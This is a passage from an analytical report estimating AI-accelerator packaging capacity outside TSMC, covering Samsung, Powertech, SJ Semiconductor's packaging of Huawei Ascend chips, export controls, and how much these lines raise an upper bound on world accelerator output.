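If Baidu did stockpile, the year a card shipped is weak evidence of when or where its package was made. An analyst who counts Samsung's logic wafers could also wrongly assume that Samsung packaged the resulting chips. Any P800 packaged on a Chinese line belongs in the total for China.

Baidu is unlikely to be a large I-Cube customer in the next few years. Its talks with Samsung about a 2-nanometre accelerator stalled after Donald Trump took office, according to a Korean newspaper report cited in TrendForce's *Samsung-Baidu 2nm Chip Deal Reportedly Stalls Amid U.S.-China Tensions* (2025). Chen and Wang's *Samsung vanishes from Baidu's AI chip roadmap amid rising geopolitical tensions* reports that Baidu later published a five-year plan for its Kunlun chips without naming a manufacturer.

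### Rebellions, Preferred Networks and possible larger customers

The South Korean startup Rebellions has the best-documented current accelerator that uses I-Cube. Its chip, REBEL-Quad, later called Rebel 100, has four 320 mm² processor dies and four stacks of HBM3E. Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung makes the dies and packages them with I-Cube S. In a release from Rebellions, Samsung confirmed that it supplied the 4-nanometre process and the advanced packaging.

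ServeTheHome's *Rebellions REBEL-Quad UCIe and 144GB HBM3E Accelerator at Hot Chips 2025*, however, describes the package as CoWoS-S. Samsung's confirmation makes I-Cube S more likely, and the two processes are easy to confuse because they are so similar. An analyst who relied on that label would assign the chip's wafers to TSMC.

Rebellions' volumes are unknown, but the chip's size shows that it needs little capacity. The dies and HBM stacks cover about 1,760 mm², using Epoch AI's figure of 121 mm² per stack. If the interposer is up to 10% larger than that, the usual formula gives 21–24 packages per wafer. Even 100,000 accelerators, a large order for a startup, would take fewer than 5,000 wafers.

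On 9 July 2024 Samsung announced that it would provide Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, with 2-nanometre manufacturing and I-Cube S packaging. Gaonchips, a South Korean design firm, was to develop the chip, and Samsung gave no specifications, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Foundry to build 2nm processors with HBM for Japanese AI firm*. The announcement is evidence of a development contract but does not confirm any output, so it should add nothing to an estimate of past production.

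An order from Nvidia, a much larger customer, would change the estimate. TweakTown's *Samsung wins advanced chip packaging order from NVIDIA for AI GPUs* relays a report by the Korean publication TheElec that Samsung had won a 2.5D packaging order from Nvidia for a package with four HBM stacks. TweakTown connected the order with Blackwell, but the main Blackwell chip has eight stacks. The sources were unnamed, and de Vries-Gao later described TSMC as packaging all of Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, so the order should not go into a central estimate.

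Nvidia now buys AI chips from Samsung. Jensen Huang confirmed in March 2026 that Samsung was producing the Groq LP30 accelerator, according to Beijing Bulletin's *Samsung foundry rebound gathers pace on AI chip wins*. But Groq's designs have relied on memory inside the processor die instead of HBM, so this chip may not need a 2.5D package. If so, an upper bound on AI chip production based on 2.5D packaging capacity would not cover it, even if the bound counted every packaging line. The same article mentions an eight-year AI chip contract with Tesla worth about $16.5 billion. It doesn't say how Samsung packages either company's chips, so neither order is evidence of I-Cube volume.

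### Powertech and panel-level packaging

Powertech, a Taiwanese packager, is trying to win work with panel-level packaging, a method of building many packages at once on a large rectangular panel. The panel wastes less space than a round wafer when packages are large. Powertech's version, PiFO, competes with CoWoS-L and is aimed at AI chips from companies other than Nvidia, according to udn's *AI、高速運算晶片解熱問題複雜 先進封裝台鏈放大招*.

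Powertech's chairman, D.K. Tsai, said in August 2026 that "everyone is looking for a solution outside TSMC," The Standard reported. Powertech is developing the technology with AMD and with Broadcom, which designs custom accelerators for other companies. AMD's bridge programme also includes ASE and SPIL. Powertech plans to invest $400 million in a joint venture with Broadcom in Singapore, where Tsai said production could begin in 2028.

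The joint venture's capacity and products are not public, but Intel's spending allows a crude estimate of its scale. Intel plans to spend $2.7 billion equipping its Penang plant, and analysts expect its EMIB-T capacity to reach 40,000–45,000 CoWoS-equivalent wafers a month by the end of 2028. If that money paid for all of the capacity, each 1,000 wafers a month would cost $60–68 million, and $400 million would buy about 6,000 a month.

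That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Intel's budget also covers Foveros Direct, and some EMIB-T lines are elsewhere. Powertech may have to pay for a building as well as equipment, and Broadcom may contribute its own money. Still, 6,000 a month would be only about 2% of the 260,000 that analysts expect TSMC to have by then.

Customers have shown interest in panels, but their commitment is less clear. Powertech says customers are waiting for it to increase production. When Reuters asked Lisa Su whether Powertech's panels could be an alternative to TSMC's technology, she did not answer directly. Rani Borkar, who leads hardware for Microsoft's Azure cloud, said that panels would reduce waste for large AI chips, but that Microsoft had not decided whether or when to use them. The industry has not yet shown that panels work for the largest packages.

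TSMC is developing its own panel process, CoPoS (Chip-on-Panel-on-Substrate). In April 2026 it said it had built a pilot line and expected production within a couple of years. Once production starts, a count limited to CoWoS will miss some of TSMC's own capacity as well.

### Interposers from UMC and Vanguard

Overflow from TSMC has also increased demand for interposers from UMC and Vanguard, a smaller Taiwanese foundry, according to udn. As with UMC and SPIL, these interposer wafers are not extra capacity, because the foundries supply them to packagers such as ASE and Amkor.

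Interposer sales could still help check the packagers' figures, because ASE and Amkor cannot use more wafers of full silicon interposers than foundries sell them. This limit does not apply to their fan-out processes, which need no silicon interposer, or to bridge processes, where one wafer of silicon supplies many packages. An analyst would also have to exclude interposers that go to TSMC, as GlobalFoundries' will.

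### Why many small lines are hard to count

Each small packaging line takes about as much investigation as a large one, with less information available. Equipment makers, customers and brokers all estimate TSMC's packaging capacity because it is so important. At Epoch AI's estimated CoWoS prices, the 7,250 wafers calculated for Baidu would be worth only $87–123 million, too little to notice in Samsung's accounts.

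Small suppliers also change what they make. Samsung packaged Baidu's first and third chips but not its second. An estimate that was accurate when it was made can therefore be badly wrong later.

Errors in estimating each line's capacity matter less when there are many lines. Suppose ten lines each have a capacity of 1,000 wafers a month, and an analyst's estimate of each is typically off by 50%. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is typically off by only about 16%, or 1,600 wafers. But if the analyst doesn't know about three of the lines, the total leaves out 3,000 wafers, with no opposite error to offset them. For an upper bound, finding every line matters more than measuring each one precisely.

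Yole Group's 2026 survey covers the finances of the 30 largest OSATs and mentions more than six new ones in India that will begin with older kinds of packaging. Most of these companies' capacity is irrelevant to accelerators. The analyst has to identify the lines that can attach HBM to a large processor, which can't be done from a company's total packaging revenue.

### Whether they could matter before 2028

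To matter in 2027, the small suppliers would need a customer much larger than any confirmed so far. DIGITIMES expects demand for 2.165 million CoWoS wafers that year. Five per cent of that is about 108,000 wafers, or 9,000 a month. At 16 packages per wafer, that would make 1.7 million accelerators, about 15 times the number of cards Kunlunxin shipped in 2025.

Public evidence of a customer that large would probably appear well in advance. Google's reported move to EMIB led to months of press reports about its design, substrates and HBM testing before Intel began volume production. There is no comparable public evidence of a Samsung I-Cube accelerator due in 2027. Powertech's joint venture will come too late, and UMC and Vanguard add no separate packages.

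A central estimate through 2027 can therefore put Samsung and the smaller suppliers at about 1% of TSMC's capacity, or leave them out with little loss of accuracy. A strict upper bound should include them, because Samsung could have idle lines or an undisclosed order. TweakTown mentioned earlier reports that Samsung was buying up 2.5D equipment, which would fit either possibility. An allowance of 9,000 wafers a month for 2027 is a judgement, but it is 15 times the highest volume that Baidu's 2025 shipments could account for.

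The estimate needs revisiting for 2028, because analysts cited by udn expect ASE, Amkor and other packagers outside TSMC to have capacity equivalent to 110,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of that year. That total may already include Powertech, so adding its Singapore plant without checking could count its capacity twice.

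## Chinese packaging for Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI accelerators, which it sells under the name Ascend. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 of them in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Chinese lines apparently package the Ascend chips, so a count of TSMC's CoWoS wafers misses them, even though TSMC made many of their processor dies.

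The strongest evidence points to SJ Semiconductor, a company in Jiangsu province, as a packager of Ascend chips. Its revenue suggests it packaged the equivalent of 30,000–42,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, about enough for 800,000 Ascend chips. A shortage of HBM seems to have limited Huawei's production more than a shortage of packaging lines.

### Who packages the chips

In June 2025, DIGITIMES listed SJ Semiconductor as a supplier of CoWoS-like packaging and reported that it had received orders from Huawei. The report did not specify the product or volume. Huawei also designs phone and server processors, so the orders could in principle be for those chips rather than Ascends.

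SJ's accounts make it more likely that the company packaged Ascends. It earned about 85% of mainland China's 2.5D packaging revenue in 2024, according to a consultancy's figure in SJ's listing prospectus, which Chen and Li (2025) summarise in *核心新股周巡礼系列 9*. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascends that year (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*). If other Chinese companies had packaged most of those chips, they would have had to do it for very little money. However, Huawei might have packaged them on its own line, which would earn no packaging revenue and so would not affect the 85%.

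The evidence about other companies is weaker:

- **JCET and Tongfu** are large Chinese OSATs. Patel and colleagues report that both are building capacity to stack memory dies from CXMT, China's leading memory maker, into HBM. This would help Huawei, but stacking memory is a different job from bonding finished HBM next to a processor, and it adds nothing to accelerator packaging capacity.
- **Huatian**, another large Chinese OSAT, should count for nothing until a credible report ties it to an Ascend order.
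- **Huawei-linked firms** may do some of the work. Patel and colleagues write that Huawei wants to own its logic, memory and packaging, and describe a growing network of related chip factories and toolmakers. They identify no packaging plant or volume, so this is evidence of an ambition.

Analysts could also count SJ's capacity twice because the company has changed its name. It began as a joint venture between JCET and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and took its present name after SMIC sold its 55.87% stake in 2021. Older reports that credit the SMIC–JCET venture with advanced packaging are describing SJ's lines.

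DIGITIMES's categories raise a similar problem. In June 2025 it forecast global CoWoS and CoWoS-like capacity of 1.313 million wafers in 2026, with CoWoS-like capacity making up 28%, or about 370,000. That report discusses SJ as a CoWoS-like supplier, but DIGITIMES's later forecast for 2027 names only ASE and Amkor. An analyst who adds an estimate of Chinese capacity to the 2026 figure is probably counting SJ twice.

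### Two halves in the 910C

Huawei's main accelerator of 2025 was the Ascend 910C. It contains two processor dies of about 665 mm² each, and the older 910B contains one die of the same kind. The SemiAnalysis figures imply eight HBM stacks per 910C.

Nvidia's Blackwell also has two large dies and eight HBM stacks, but TSMC puts them all on one interposer. Lennart Heim, a researcher then at RAND, judged in 2025 that the 910C probably has two separate silicon interposers on a shared substrate, each carrying one die and half of the HBM. Data moving between the dies would then have to pass through the substrate's coarser wiring, and Heim thought this would give the link at most a tenth of the bandwidth of Blackwell's.

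The design makes the chip easier to package. With Epoch AI's 121 mm² for each HBM stack and up to 10% of extra area, the usual formula gives:

| | Interposer area | Interposers per wafer | 910C chips per wafer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two interposers per chip | 1,150–1,260 mm² | 37–42 | 19–21 |
| One interposer per chip | 2,300–2,530 mm² | 15–17 | 15–17 |

A single interposer for the 910C would be close to the largest silicon interposer that SJ makes in volume, which is about three reticles, or roughly 2,500 mm². Using two interposers avoids that limit and yields about a quarter more chips per wafer. Because each 910C contains two modules, an analyst has to halve a Chinese line's reported module output to get the number of 910Cs.

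A teardown cited by Epoch AI found that a 910C contained dies made by TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK hynix. That chip's logic and memory were therefore already included in world supply figures, and only its packaging was missing. Comparing TSMC's logic output with its CoWoS output might reveal such a gap, but only if the analyst knew the dies were for accelerators.

### The Ascend 950

Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two smaller dies of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI attributes the smaller size to yield. Huawei now depends more on SMIC, whose manufacturing process is less mature than TSMC's, and a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect.

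The Ascend 950 comes in two versions. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, uses HBM and reads memory at 4 TB per second. The 950PR was already in mass production in the first quarter and reads memory at 1.6 TB per second, half the 910C's rate. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses memory similar to LPDDR, the cheaper kind found in phones. An image said to be of the 950PR shows two compute dies in the middle, what seem to be input/output dies beside them, and memory modules too far away to be HBM.

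If that is right, the 950PR may need much less advanced packaging than the 910C. Its memory can connect through ordinary substrate wiring, although the compute dies still need some link to each other. If an interposer carried the two compute dies and 200 mm² of input/output silicon, about 1,000 mm² in all, a wafer would hold about 50 interposers, more than twice as many as for the 910C. If Huawei joined the dies through the substrate alone, the 950PR would need no interposer wafers.

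This matters because the 950PR accounts for half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026:

| Chip | Memory source | Units in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 950PR | Non-HBM, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 750,000 chips with HBM would need at most 36,000–40,000 wafers at the 910C's rate. The 950PR would add about 15,000 if it uses a 1,000 mm² interposer and none if it uses a plain substrate. Huawei would therefore need between 36,000 and 55,000 wafers for packaging in 2026, before accounting for defects. The total number of chips is also uncertain, although Epoch AI notes that the Wall Street Journal reported the same figure, 1.5 million, as Huawei's own expectation.

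### What SJ Semiconductor discloses

SJ listed on Shanghai's STAR Market in the first half of 2026, and its filings are the best public evidence about Chinese 2.5D capacity. It reports revenue from "multi-chip integrated packaging", which is mainly 2.5D work. The figures to mid-2025 come from its prospectus, and those for 2026 come from its unaudited half-year report, *2026 年半年度报告* (2026). The last column converts this revenue into wafers by the method used for ASE, with Epoch AI's CoWoS prices and an exchange rate of 7 yuan to the dollar.

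| Period | Multi-chip packaging revenue | Share of SJ's revenue | CoWoS-equivalent wafers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 86 million yuan | 5% | 700–1,000 |
| 2023 | 745 million yuan | 25% | 6,000–9,000 |
| 2024 | 2.08 billion yuan | 44% | 17,000–25,000 |
| First half of 2025 | 1.78 billion yuan | 56% | 15,000–21,000 |
| First half of 2026 | 1.83 billion yuan | 54% | 15,000–22,000 |

Doubling the figure for the first half of 2025 gives 30,000–42,000 wafers for the year. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If the rest were 910Bs with one interposer each, the 805,000 chips needed 35,000–39,000 wafers, not counting losses to defects.

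The match is closer than the method's accuracy would justify, because the estimate uses TSMC's price per wafer and SJ's could be quite different. SJ cut its prices in 2024 to win more business from its main customers. Some customers also supply their own silicon interposers, and the share of sales made on those terms rose in the first half of 2025. Both mean that SJ earns less per wafer than TSMC and packages more wafers than the table shows. On the other hand, the revenue includes a stacked package for phone processors that entered volume production in 2025, and SJ may package accelerators for other Chinese designers. The real figure could plausibly be half or twice the estimate.

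Chen and Li report that utilisation of SJ Semiconductor's multi-chip lines rose in the first half of 2025, but they give neither a percentage nor the company's current capacity in wafers. SJ warns investors that a few leading companies dominate demand for this kind of packaging and that losing orders from a main customer would hurt its results, but it does not name these companies. Such concentrated demand would be consistent with a business built largely on packaging Ascend chips.

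Its expansion plans are more specific:

- A project described in the prospectus will add 16,000 wafers a month of 2.5D and stacked packaging, along with 80,000 wafers a month of bumping. It costs 8.4 billion yuan, of which SJ planned to raise 4 billion from the listing.
- A second project in the prospectus will add 4,000 wafers a month of 3D packaging.
- In May 2026 SJ began building a 9.8 billion yuan plant in Jiangyin for bumping, wafer-level packaging and multi-chip packaging.
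- In June 2026 it began a plant of about 10 billion yuan in Shanghai for 3D packaging.

At 7 yuan to the dollar, the first project costs about $75 million per 1,000 wafers a month, a little more than the $60–68 million implied by Intel's budget for Penang, so the plan is plausible for its price. If used entirely for chips like the 910C, 16,000 wafers a month would yield 3.6–4.0 million chips a year before defects, more than twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

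Adding that number to the present rate could count some capacity twice, depending on how much of the project is already running. Jiangsu province has listed it as a major project since 2023, so some of its lines may have contributed to the revenue in the table. The two plants begun in 2026 are unlikely to package anything that year.

### Estimates from dies and memory

The best-known estimates of Ascend output do not use packaging capacity at all. In March 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. He reported that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies that ended up with Huawei, despite US export controls. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs were surviving the packaging process. The calculation is short:

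- 2,000,000 dies ÷ 2 per chip = 1,000,000 possible 910Cs
- 1,000,000 × 0.75 = 750,000 working 910Cs

Packaging enters only as a loss rate. The calculation assumes that Huawei's packagers can handle every die, however long that takes.

The loss rate is also ambiguous. If each half of a 910C fails independently and the packager cannot test the halves before joining them, a 75% yield for the whole chip means that about 87% of the halves work. A packager that tested the halves first and joined only the good ones would get about 870,000 chips from the same dies. The 75% figure comes from unnamed sources and dates from early in the chip's production, so it may well understate later yields.

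Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, and that this stock and SMIC's output together could supply far more Ascends in 2025 than Huawei would finish. They also estimated that Chinese companies had acquired 13 million HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung, and considered the total enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. From these estimates they forecast production of 805,000 Ascends in 2025, and they rejected a reported figure of 200,000 as far too low.

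At eight stacks per chip, 13 million stacks would make at most 1.63 million 910Cs, so the conversion to 1.6 million allows for almost no packaging failures. With the CSIS loss rate, the same stacks would make about 1.2 million. The packaging yields in the two best-known estimates therefore differ by more than 20 percentage points, even though their headline numbers are similar.

The CSIS figure of 750,000 and the SemiAnalysis figure of 805,000 are similar partly by coincidence. The CSIS figure is the number of chips that could eventually be made from a stockpile of dies, none of them from SMIC. The SemiAnalysis figure is one year's output of two products, using dies from both TSMC and SMIC. Later evidence supports the main premise of each. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 800,000, and the teardown confirmed that Huawei was still using TSMC's dies and Korean memory. However, Epoch AI's estimate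 is only partly independent of SemiAnalysis's, because it takes some of its inputs, including CXMT's wafer volumes, from SemiAnalysis.

The SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026 has been less accurate. SemiAnalysis expected Ascend output to fall because CXMT would make only about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000–300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's estimate for chips with Chinese HBM is similar, at 240,000, but its total is much higher because a stockpile of foreign HBM remained and Huawei built the 950PR with other memory, which SemiAnalysis had considered unsuitable for leading language models.

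### Whether packaging limits output

The evidence that a shortage of packaging lines holds Huawei back is poor. A 25% loss in packaging is a yield problem, and it does not show that lines are scarce.

SJ's results for the first half of 2026 are the most direct test. The company installed new equipment during the period and its depreciation costs rose, yet multi-chip packaging revenue grew by only 2.6%. SJ said the core materials for this work were in tight supply, without naming them, and warned that it might not find enough orders to fill its planned capacity. If customers had been queuing for its lines, the new equipment would normally have raised revenue quickly. The test is not decisive, because lower prices or more customer-supplied interposers could hide some growth in volume.

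The flat revenue also fits Epoch AI's chip count, which implies about 750,000 Ascends with HBM in 2026, compared with 800,000 Ascends in 2025. If the 950PR goes through other lines or needs only a simple package, SJ's 2.5D work would be expected to stay flat.

Logic dies seem to limit Ascend production less than HBM does. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process at least 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, and that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. Their estimate depends on SMIC's yield and on how much capacity goes to phone chips. Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950, which suggests that yield was a concern.

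Evidence beyond these models also suggests that HBM is the constraint. Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its HBM controls during trade talks and, according to SemiAnalysis, did not ask for access to TSMC or for lithography tools. Huawei also gave the 950PR half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, a large sacrifice for a company with enough HBM. These two facts deserve more weight than SemiAnalysis's forecasts, because SemiAnalysis argues for stricter HBM controls.

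Packaging yield still affects output when HBM is scarce, because each failed package can destroy the memory attached to it. At eight stacks per chip, two million stacks would make 250,000 chips with no losses, 187,500 at a 75% yield and 237,500 at 95%. Raising the yield from 75% to 95% would therefore give Huawei about a quarter more chips from the same memory, without new packaging lines.

Packaging capacity would become a limit if the memory shortage ended suddenly. SemiAnalysis calculated that China's logic output could support more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM. Packaging that many would take 20,000–22,000 wafers a month, at least five times SJ's estimated rate in the first half of the year and more than its planned 16,000. Forecasts that assume HBM controls are removed therefore need a packaging limit, though it has little effect on forecasts with the controls in place.

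Under Epoch AI's forecast for Chinese HBM, that point does not arrive by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that domestic memory could support about 1 million H100-equivalents that year, or the combined computing power of 1 million Nvidia H100s. The Ascend 960, due in 2027, should match about one H100. If it has twice the 950's silicon and eight HBM stacks, about 12 would fit on a wafer, and packaging a million in a year would take about 7,000 wafers a month.

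Package size may be a harder problem than the number of packaging lines. Huawei plans to quadruple performance per chip between the 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, but SMIC's next process adds only about 20% to transistor density. Epoch AI concludes that most of the gain has to come from more silicon in each package. If added silicon supplied all of the gain that density doesn't, the 970 would need about 3.3 times the 950's logic area, or 2,700 mm². That is more than SJ's volume process can hold, even before adding memory. SJ said in its half-year report that it had developed a process with silicon bridges for six-reticle packages, but it has not reported volume production.

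### Export controls on tools and materials

The US Commerce Department put SJ on its Entity List in December 2020, so suppliers need a licence to sell it items covered by US export rules. SJ's multi-chip revenue grew from 86 million yuan in 2022 to more than 2 billion in 2024, so the listing has not stopped it from equipping lines. SJ still lists the loss of foreign supplies as a risk, and by mid-2026 it had spent about 55 million yuan testing Chinese-made grinding and dicing machines and packaging materials. Some of those products had reached trial production.

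Export controls on tools are weak for packaging because 2.5D lines need less precise equipment than the factories that make leading-edge processors, and a packager can often accept a slower machine. Patel and colleagues give the example of the bonding machines that the Korean company Hanmi sells for stacking HBM. Exports of the newest ones to China are restricted, but older machines can do the work more slowly at little extra cost.

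Gaps between countries' export controls also help Chinese firms. In 2025, CXMT could still buy advanced Japanese equipment for making through-silicon vias. Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American controls months later or not at all, which gave Chinese buyers time to stockpile. SemiAnalysis argues that controls on CXMT alone would also fail because OSATs such as JCET and Tongfu could do the restricted steps for it.

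Controls on the memory and dies that go into the package have had more effect. The US announced its HBM restrictions on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Between those dates, according to SemiAnalysis, Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China, enough for nearly 900,000 910Cs before packaging losses. Epoch AI expects China's stock of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. Huawei's production of HBM-based Ascends would then be limited by how much HBM Chinese memory makers and smugglers can supply. A separate US rule, which favours approved packaging firms, makes it harder for Chinese designers to obtain new dies from TSMC.

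## How much the uncounted capacity changes the bound

Companies other than TSMC packaged roughly one in twelve of the world's high-end accelerators in 2025, so a bound that counted only TSMC was about 9% too low. By the end of 2028, analysts expect the other companies' capacity to reach 42–60% of TSMC's. The two figures are not comparable because the first counts finished accelerators and the second counts installed lines, some of which will package server processors or stand idle.

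### The bound at three dates

If companies outside TSMC supply a share s of the world total, the corrected bound is:

world bound = TSMC bound ÷ (1 − s)

Packages per wafer and yield cancel out if they are the same at every company. The examples below assume ten working packages per wafer, close to the average of 10.3 implied by DIGITIMES's forecast for 2027.

In June 2025 DIGITIMES forecast that about 8% of that year's high-end cloud accelerators would use CoWoS-like packaging. Epoch AI's estimates imply that TSMC could process about 645,000 wafers in 2025:

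- TSMC alone: 645,000 × 10 = 6.45 million accelerators
- All companies: 6.45 million ÷ 0.92 = 7.0 million, or 1.09 times as many

For 2026, DIGITIMES forecast worldwide capacity of 1.313 million wafers, 28% of it CoWoS-like:

- TSMC alone: 1,313,000 × 0.72 × 10 = 9.5 million
- All companies: 1,313,000 × 10 = 13.1 million, or 1.39 times as many

For the end of 2028, the unnamed analysts whom udn cited in September 2026 expect 260,000 wafers a month at TSMC and the equivalent of 110,000 at ASE, Amkor and others. They give Intel's EMIB-T capacity as 40,000–45,000:

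- TSMC alone: 260,000 × 10 = 2.6 million accelerators a month
- With the 110,000: 3.7 million, or 1.42 times as many
- With Intel's capacity on top: 4.1–4.15 million, or about 1.6 times as many

### Why 8% of accelerators can mean 28% of capacity

Almost all of the multiplier's rise from 1.09 to 1.39 within a year comes from the change of measure. DIGITIMES expected worldwide capacity to grow by 48% to 1,313,000 wafers in 2026, which implies 1,313,000 ÷ 1.48 = 887,000 wafers in 2025. It expected TSMC's monthly capacity to grow by 26% to 88,000 wafers, so TSMC would have ended 2025 at about 70,000. Starting from Epoch AI's figure of 35,000–40,000 for the end of 2024, TSMC could process 630,000–660,000 wafers during 2025. That leaves 230,000–260,000 for everyone else, or 26–29% of the total.

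DIGITIMES's figures imply that the other companies had more than a quarter of the world's capacity in 2025 but made 8% of its accelerators. Per wafer of capacity, they made about a quarter as many accelerators as TSMC. Some of their capacity was used for server processors and network chips, and some lines were not yet qualified or had too few orders.

A rough check supports the lower figure. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers used about 561,000 wafers' worth of packaging in 2025. If accelerators packaged elsewhere were similar in size and made up 8% of the total, they needed about 561,000 × 0.08 ÷ 0.92 = 49,000 wafers. The earlier estimates for SJ Semiconductor, ASE and Samsung add up to 36,000–57,000 wafers, before counting Amkor. The two results agree partly by luck, but both are far below 230,000.

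Most of the 8% may be Huawei's. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 Ascend chips would be 8% of a world total of 10 million. Its estimates for Nvidia, Amazon and Huawei add up to 6.4 million, and Google and AMD account for much of the rest. DIGITIMES listed SJ, which has orders from Huawei, among the CoWoS-like suppliers, though it may have left some Ascends out of its "high-end" category. If Huawei accounts for most of the 8%, a TSMC-only bound on American designers' output in 2025 was nearly right, and the bound on world output was wrong mainly because of China.

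The 28% forecast now looks too high as a measure of what companies used. In November 2026, DIGITIMES put 2027 CoWoS-like demand at ASE and Amkor at 5.5 times the 2026 level, according to 聯合新聞網, which implies about 85,000 wafers in 2026. SJ's first-half revenue suggests another 30,000–44,000 for the full year. The total of 115,000–129,000 wafers is about a third of the 368,000 that DIGITIMES had forecast as capacity. If TSMC's capacity rose from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month during 2026, it could process about 1.2 million wafers that year, and the other companies added only about 10% to that.

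A ceiling for 2026 should still use 1.39, unless the analyst can show that the idle lines could not have packaged accelerators. A central estimate should use 1.1 or less, because many of the wafers at ASE and Amkor carried other chips.

For 2027, DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) gives TSMC 85.8% of 26 million accelerators. That leaves 3.7 million for other companies, a multiplier of 1.17. The 3.7 million should include some of Amazon's Trainium 3 chips, which DIGITIMES expects Intel to start packaging with EMIB-M in the first half of 2027. DIGITIMES does not expect Google's ninth-generation TPU to use EMIB-T until the first half of 2028, later than other reports suggest.

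### Whether the 2028 total includes Intel

The udn article is unclear about whether the 110,000 wafers a month for suppliers outside TSMC include Intel's. Its opening paragraph lists Intel among those suppliers, which suggests that they do. But the sentence with the 110,000 figure names only ASE, Amkor "and others". The article then gives Intel's capacity separately and describes it as still small beside the earlier figures, which would be an odd comparison if one of those figures already included Intel.

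Other forecasts make it more likely that the 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028 excludes Intel's capacity. DIGITIMES expects ASE to reach 45,000 a month by the end of 2027 and Amkor 20,000, or 65,000 together. If the 110,000 included Intel's 40,000–45,000, only 65,000–70,000 would be left for ASE, Amkor and all the smaller suppliers. They would have added almost nothing in a year, although ASE is building factories as fast as it can and Powertech's new lines are due to open.

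If the group total excludes Intel, the rest of the group has to grow by 69% in 2028. That is fast, but the total may also include Samsung, Powertech or SJ, whose plans would account for part of that growth. The forecasts come from different analysts, who may convert packages into wafers differently, so comparing them does not show whether the total includes Intel. An upper bound should count Intel as additional and use 1.6.

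A central estimate of accelerator output should be much lower than either capacity figure suggests. DIGITIMES expects TSMC to reach 220,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *研調估2027半導體產值破2兆美元 台積電市占衝71.3%*. Intel's 15,000–20,000 and the 65,000 at ASE and Amkor total 80,000–85,000, or 36–39% of TSMC's capacity. Yet the number of accelerators made outside TSMC that year should equal only 17% of the number made at TSMC. If outside capacity produces as many accelerators per wafer in 2028, the multiplier for accelerators that year will be about 1.25.

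That estimate is crude because it compares a full year's accelerators with year-end capacity and leaves out Chinese lines. But it fits TrendForce's view, reported in 聯合新聞網's *集邦：隨光罩極限突破 台積電CoWoS-L穩居先進封裝主流至2028年*, that CoWoS-L will remain the main package for AI chips until 2028 despite competition from EMIB-T.

### Disagreement about TSMC itself

Analysts have also disagreed widely about TSMC's capacity at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's range of 90,000–110,000 wafers a month comes from Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, a post on the industry forum SemiWiki with a chart whose file name contains the date 31 December 2024. In about May 2026, Castellano's *AI Chip Packaging Constraints Create an Opening for Intel's EMIB Technology* gave a target of 130,000–160,000 "by 2026–2027". In July, Nystedt (2026) relayed a rumour that TSMC had raised its target from 110,000 to 130,000.

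| Published | Source | TSMC at the end of 2026 (wpm) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About December 2024 | Nenni | 90,000–110,000 |
| June 2025 | DIGITIMES | 88,000 |
| December 2025 | Commercial Times | 120,000–130,000 |
| About May 2026 | Castellano | 130,000–160,000, possibly not until 2027 |
| July 2026 | Nystedt | 130,000 |
| September 2026 | Analysts cited by udn | 130,000 |

Most of this spread comes from the dates of the forecasts. In June 2025 DIGITIMES expected Nvidia's orders to weaken and thought a shortage in 2026 was fairly unlikely, but the shortage continued and TSMC expanded faster. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives equipment lead times of at least seven to nine months, so TSMC had to order the machines for December 2026 by about May. Estimates published from July onwards also deserve more weight because TSMC had already ordered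 most of the equipment for the capacity they describe.

If TSMC's capacity grows linearly from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 88,000 at the end of 2026, it totals 948,000 wafers for 2026. If it grows to 130,000 instead, the total is 1.2 million. The difference of about 250,000 wafers is roughly twice the 115,000–129,000 that companies outside TSMC seem to have processed. Replacing an old TSMC figure therefore changes a 2026 output estimate more than adding every missing packaging line.

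By 2028 the comparison reverses. The analysts cited by udn expect TSMC to reach 260,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, though Nystedt mentioned market hopes for 240,000–260,000 a year earlier. Even if TSMC's 2028 capacity were 20% higher than the analysts expect, the extra 52,000 wafers a month would be less than half of the 110,000–155,000 that a TSMC-only count would omit.

### What Epoch AI's shares measure

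The shares Epoch AI calculates can be too high because it divides the packaging needs of all Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips, including any packaged outside TSMC, by TSMC's capacity alone.

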